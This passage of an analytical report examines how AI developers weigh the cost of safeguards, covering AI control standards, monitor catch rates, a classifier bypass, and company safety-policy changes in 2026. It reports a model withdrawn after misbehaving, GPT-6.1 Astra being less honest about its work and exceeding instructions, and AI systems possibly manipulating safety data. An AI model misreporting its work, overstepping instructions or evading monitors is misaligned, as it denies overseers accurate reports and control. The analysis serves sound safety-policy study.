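There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In Fernández Domingos and Han's (2026) *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people chose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. The unsafe move also paid more but raised the player's own risk of a setback. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when that risk could reach 90% instead of 60%, but found no significant difference. In an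 unplanned analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and also tended to when they fell behind. Since the players risked only their own winnings, this is weak evidence about companies, but it fits the idea that a developer's limit depends on what its rivals do.

Governments could also pay part of the cost of protection. In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidizing a developer typically makes everyone safer if that developer is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, but often makes everyone less safe if it is only somewhat more safety-conscious.

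### Reasons to insist on the strict standard

The adoption threshold leaves out some advantages of the strict standard, including that outsiders can more easily refute a developer's claim to meet it. Testers can refute a claim that a protocol holds against the strongest attacker by breaking the protocol once, whereas a developer that claims only to stop realistic attackers can reply that the testers were unrealistically good. Passing the tests is weaker evidence than failing them, since a better attacker may come along. Being easy to refute is most valuable when a developer acts only under outside pressure. Redwood Research favors methods that outsiders can evaluate and that still work if the company isn't sincerely trying.

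The strict standard also doesn't depend on an estimate of the attacker's skill, where even a small error matters. If a monitor's threshold is set to catch 80% of attacks at a separation of 3, it catches 44% when the true separation is 2 and 12% when it is 1.

A less demanding standard can also do harm by making a system look safer than it is. Suppose the developer uses its agent more widely after adopting protocol B. B stops 80% of attacks by weak attackers, so use would have to grow fivefold to cancel the benefit, but an 11% increase is enough with strong attackers because B stops only 10% of their attacks. The developer could limit this danger by stating which attackers it tuned B for and keeping the agent away from work that stronger ones might target.

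A strict standard can also create false confidence if staff quietly work around it. The employees Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed generally believed they were protecting their company, and its official policy did not show what they were actually doing. An outside inspector who reads only a developer's written protocol could be misled in the same way.

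## What developers have done when safeguards proved costly

The argument that strict tuning backfires rests on the assumption that a developer with a burdensome safeguard will weaken or drop it instead of accepting a delay or building a less burdensome one. Companies' actions between 2024 and 2026 partly test that assumption. In some cases they accepted the burden. In others they narrowed a safeguard while maintaining that it was still robust, or lowered the standard they had promised to meet. Cases where a developer dropped a safeguard altogether matter most to the argument and are the hardest to document.

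A case is also of little use without evidence that the developer acted because of cost. Most of that evidence comes from the companies. Admitting to relaxing a promise because of competitors damages a company's reputation, so such admissions are fairly credible. But companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate how much they have sacrificed for safety.

### Paying in usefulness, time and computing power

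Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. If biology would make up 3% of the model's use, blocking it for 60 days loses the equivalent of 1.8 days of use, while delaying the release by 60 days loses all 60. Limiting the loss to one group made a very strict standard practical, although biologists lost as much as they would have from a delay.

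Anthropic made the standard strict because of the attackers it had in mind. It cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs, which a model like Fable 5 could speed up. The company was open about the role of cost and knew biologists would be frustrated.

OpenAI accepted a smaller drawback in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex with its safeguards for "High" hacking capability switched on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, but the company considered this necessary, not sufficient, to show High capability. OpenAI treated the model as having the capability because it couldn't rule it out. It warned developers and security professionals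 that the safeguards might affect their work while it adjusted them.

The larger costs came later in the year, when OpenAI tightened control of models inside the company:

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| By July | Staff use of a model designed to work alone for long periods | Until new tests and monitoring were ready |
| By August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
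| August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 |
| September | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Canceled |

In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and learns from scores on its results. This training is one of the main ways developers improve coding agents, so stopping it slows progress directly.

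OpenAI withdrew the model in the first row after it misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter as thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee who pointed out that the company had taken down "a well loved system" even though this hurt "internal acceleration," the speed of its own research.

The August measures followed a security incident involving OpenAI's models and early signs that Astra, then unreleased, might be exceptionally good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out "critical" capabilities. OpenAI had already committed to such measures in its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, which requires safeguards during development for a model at that level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

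OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the "great cost and delays" that stricter security brought to its research. Many Astra workloads had to wait until engineers could move them to better-protected systems. OpenAI also estimates that its expanded monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. With a fixed supply of computing power, monitoring everything would leave about 83% for the work itself, and monitoring half of the work would leave about 91%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the company had moved a lot of computing power to monitoring and to alignment research, which aims to make models behave as intended.

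When monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI now expects the teams on call to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An overloaded team therefore stops honest research, whereas tired reviewers who approve by default let attacks through. Under this rule, too many false alarms reduce usefulness before they reduce safety. OpenAI later widened its internal monitoring further after outside researchers tested it.

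OpenAI also acknowledged that the September halt hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to exceed its instructions. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. In November the company described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's position is that the new requirements slow releases but give it more confidence in going ahead.

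These delays count against the idea that a developer under competitive pressure will always cut its protection. Skeptics think they were less of a sacrifice than they seem. Joshua Saxe, whom thezvi quotes, says the company behind the August pause was "pursuing its self interest," because a model that breaks out of its restrictions creates legal liability and is less useful. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports this reading, since an agent that misreports its work is a poor product. Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and had GPT-6.2 ready in November, so skipping a version probably didn't set it back far.

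Both readings fit the evidence, since OpenAI acted after seeing its models misbehave. Companies can justify spending to investors more easily when it fixes a fault that has already caused trouble than when it protects against a perfect attacker no one has observed.

Anthropic's delay in November is a better test, because no such incident preceded it. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January, and moved dozens of employees from model development to security, monitoring and safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay of at least six weeks precautionary and said it could last longer if progress on safeguards was too slow. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and their price was up 8% after the announcement. The price may have risen for other reasons, but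 investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government caused Anthropic's most expensive interruption of 2026. On June 12, three days after the launch, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The controls followed from the Amazon researchers' bypass described earlier, which in one case had also led Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

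The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. On June 26 the government allowed a group of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

During the suspension, Anthropic tested whether the bypass had given anyone a new ability. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Foreign users blocked by the order could therefore get the same results from a Chinese model.

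That comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers asked for. Someone looking for more dangerous help might have taken the same technique further, and Anthropic had a strong interest in concluding that the bypass was minor. But government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

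Even so, Anthropic trained the stricter classifier described earlier. Because of a bypass the company considered harmless, most users lost access to both models for more than two weeks, and the new classifier then produced extra false alarms. The episode is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done without government intervention. It does show that a developer can't plan for a tolerable level of small bypasses if its government treats any bypass as a failure. It also shows how a missing tool can make a rule more disruptive, since US citizens could have kept their access if Anthropic had been able to verify nationality.

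### Grading bypasses and checking users

The severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners rates each bypass on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Speeds up even experts significantly |
| Breadth | Works for one narrow purpose | Works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | Needs skill and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
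| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge to find | Widely known and available online |

The developer's response would depend on the severity rating. For the most severe class, such as a bypass that criminals are already using to cripple power grids, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and it invites security researchers to submit bypasses for review.

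Two of the criteria depend on how strong the attacker is. A technique that takes rare skill and dozens of attempts scores low for ease of use, even though the strongest attacker would have the skill and the patience. The scale therefore replaces the worst-case question of whether anyone can get through with an estimate of how many people could and what they would gain. This should prevent a lot of unnecessary blocking, but it could underrate a bypass that only one very capable group knows how to use.

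Capability gain depends on what attackers can get elsewhere, as in the Log4Shell example. Comparing a model's help with those alternatives is a sound way to judge a single incident, but if every developer does this, the least careful one determines how much protection the others think is worthwhile.

Developers have also begun to set different rules for different users. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that restrictions meant to prevent harm have created friction for people doing legitimate security work. OpenAI's program verifies users' identities, and a separate invitation-only program serves researchers who need more permissive models. Even approved users may not steal data, create malware or test systems without authorization. Anthropic has similar verification programs for security and life science professionals.

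How much safety such a program gives up depends on how well it vets users. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts at misuse and the public safeguards stop 99% of them, so ten succeed. The company then gives verified users a version whose safeguards stop only half of attacks. If criminals who passed the vetting make ten of the 1,000 attempts, five of those succeed, along with about ten of the other 990, which raises the total by half, to about 15. If the vetting were ten times as good, the program would add only about one success per 2,000 attempts.

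The strongest attacker wouldn't spread its attempts this way. A state weapons program could recruit a scientist with a real laboratory and make every attempt through the scientist's account. Verified access therefore gives a lot of protection against ordinary criminals for little burden, but against a state it is only as strong as the background check.

By the autumn, Anthropic was narrowing Fable 5's safeguards for everyone while saying they remained robust. It openly presented each update as a way to reduce false positives for honest users, but it published no catch rates that would let outsiders check whether the protection stayed as strong.

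### Lowering the standard

Anthropic's clearest retreat came in February 2026, when it removed a commitment to pause training if a model became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The commitment had been part of earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks.

Anthropic itself attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. One of its executives told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

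Anthropic lowered its standard to avoid a situation that it acknowledges hasn't happened yet. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group on AI governance, finds that Anthropic didn't reduce any safeguard already in use. The new policy changes what Anthropic promises the public it will do when its models become more dangerous. For example, Anthropic now recommends security strong enough to stop well-resourced thieves from stealing a model, but only as an industry-wide measure, and it won't promise to adopt that security alone.

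Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with commitments that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary |
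| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first row resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows. None of the three rows covers a close race in which some competitors have weak safeguards, where the model predicts the least caution. Anthropic writes that it would still strongly consider a pause in such cases. Its delay in November shows that it is willing to stop for a while without being obliged to, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise.

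For its highest threshold, Anthropic's policy also recommends that developers defend against the strongest *plausible* attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime, rather than the strongest possible ones. For new biological weapons, Anthropic considers teams with millions of dollars and recently trained scientists, because it regards such teams as realistic. The policy is stricter about evidence on AI systems themselves. Once these systems do much of the research behind a safety assessment, Anthropic wants analysts to consider that the systems may have manipulated the data.

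An earlier revision explicitly assumed a weaker attacker. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the threats that its "ASL-3" security standard has to stop. Its stated reason was that the main danger at that level was large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, which was more likely to result from a general bypass than from an employee stealing the model. Such a judgment about which attackers are realistic could save a developer a great deal, but nothing in the published explanation shows that savings motivated this one.

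Staff time clearly motivated a change in October 2024, when Anthropic extended the interval between its main safety evaluations from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval made teams concentrate on frequent tests rather than thorough ones. Anthropic (2026) also records that one round finished three days late. The looser rule may have improved protection.

The pressure on OpenAI's testing in 2025 looks less benign. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays a *Financial Times* report that evaluators had days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The report attributed the change to competition, and one tester called it reckless. OpenAI replied that it still prioritized safety and used automated tools and tests of nearly final models. Automation could explain part of the reduction, so the tests may not have weakened as much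 as the time shrank. The evidence about cost is also secondhand, unlike Anthropic's admission.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves the right to lower the company's requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Its decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026 instead moved toward stricter requirements. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also warned that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

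Critics and defenders of these companies tend to cite different decisions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin listed the abandoned pause commitment among the reasons to doubt Anthropic's intentions. Amodei answered with a list of choices that had cost the company something, including its "crazy aggressive bio filtering" and its delay in releasing Mythos. Both lists can be accurate, since a developer may accept large costs for safeguards in one product while refusing to commit to future safeguards whose cost depends on its rivals.

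### Whether anyone has dropped a safeguard

None of these cases involves a developer that switched off oversight because strict tuning was too burdensome. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research within days, but it did so because of public anger and replaced them with visible ones. Dropping its pause commitment comes closer, since Anthropic gave competition as the reason, but that commitment was a rule about when to stop, not a system for monitoring or blocking anything.

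The lack of public cases is weak evidence that developers never reject a safeguard because of its cost. A company that considers a strict protocol, decides it is too expensive and builds nothing has nothing to announce. Outsiders would not see the decision, and employees who saw it may have signed confidentiality agreements. Companies are also more likely to publicize a costly safeguard they adopted than a cheaper one they rejected. The public record therefore overstates how often developers adopt costly safeguards.

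OpenAI says that before the summer of 2026, it concentrated its monitoring on staff use of its best models and on those models' main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest activities. It didn't monitor every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI doesn't say that it left the others out to save computing power, though an overhead of around 20% would have been a reason to do so. Outsiders didn't learn how incomplete the coverage had been until the company described its improvements after a serious incident.

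Public commitments at least make a retreat visible. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi disliked Anthropic's decision to give up its hard limits but thought it more honest to break a commitment officially than silently later. This visibility also gives developers a reason to avoid such commitments, because those that never make them get no press coverage for failing to keep them.

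Common rules could reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious and make it harder for developers to omit safeguards without disclosing it. OpenAI argues for shared standards so that developers who put safety first don't fall behind, and in a policy statement it offers to work with other companies on voluntary standards, with or without government support. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a first attempt at common rules, and its voluntary commitments include audits.

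A common minimum standard removes the competitive disadvantage of safeguards only up to the level it requires. If companies must catch 80% of attacks, a company that aims for 95% still bears the extra expense alone. But audits could make omissions much easier to detect if each company has to tell its auditors which model activity it doesn't monitor and why.
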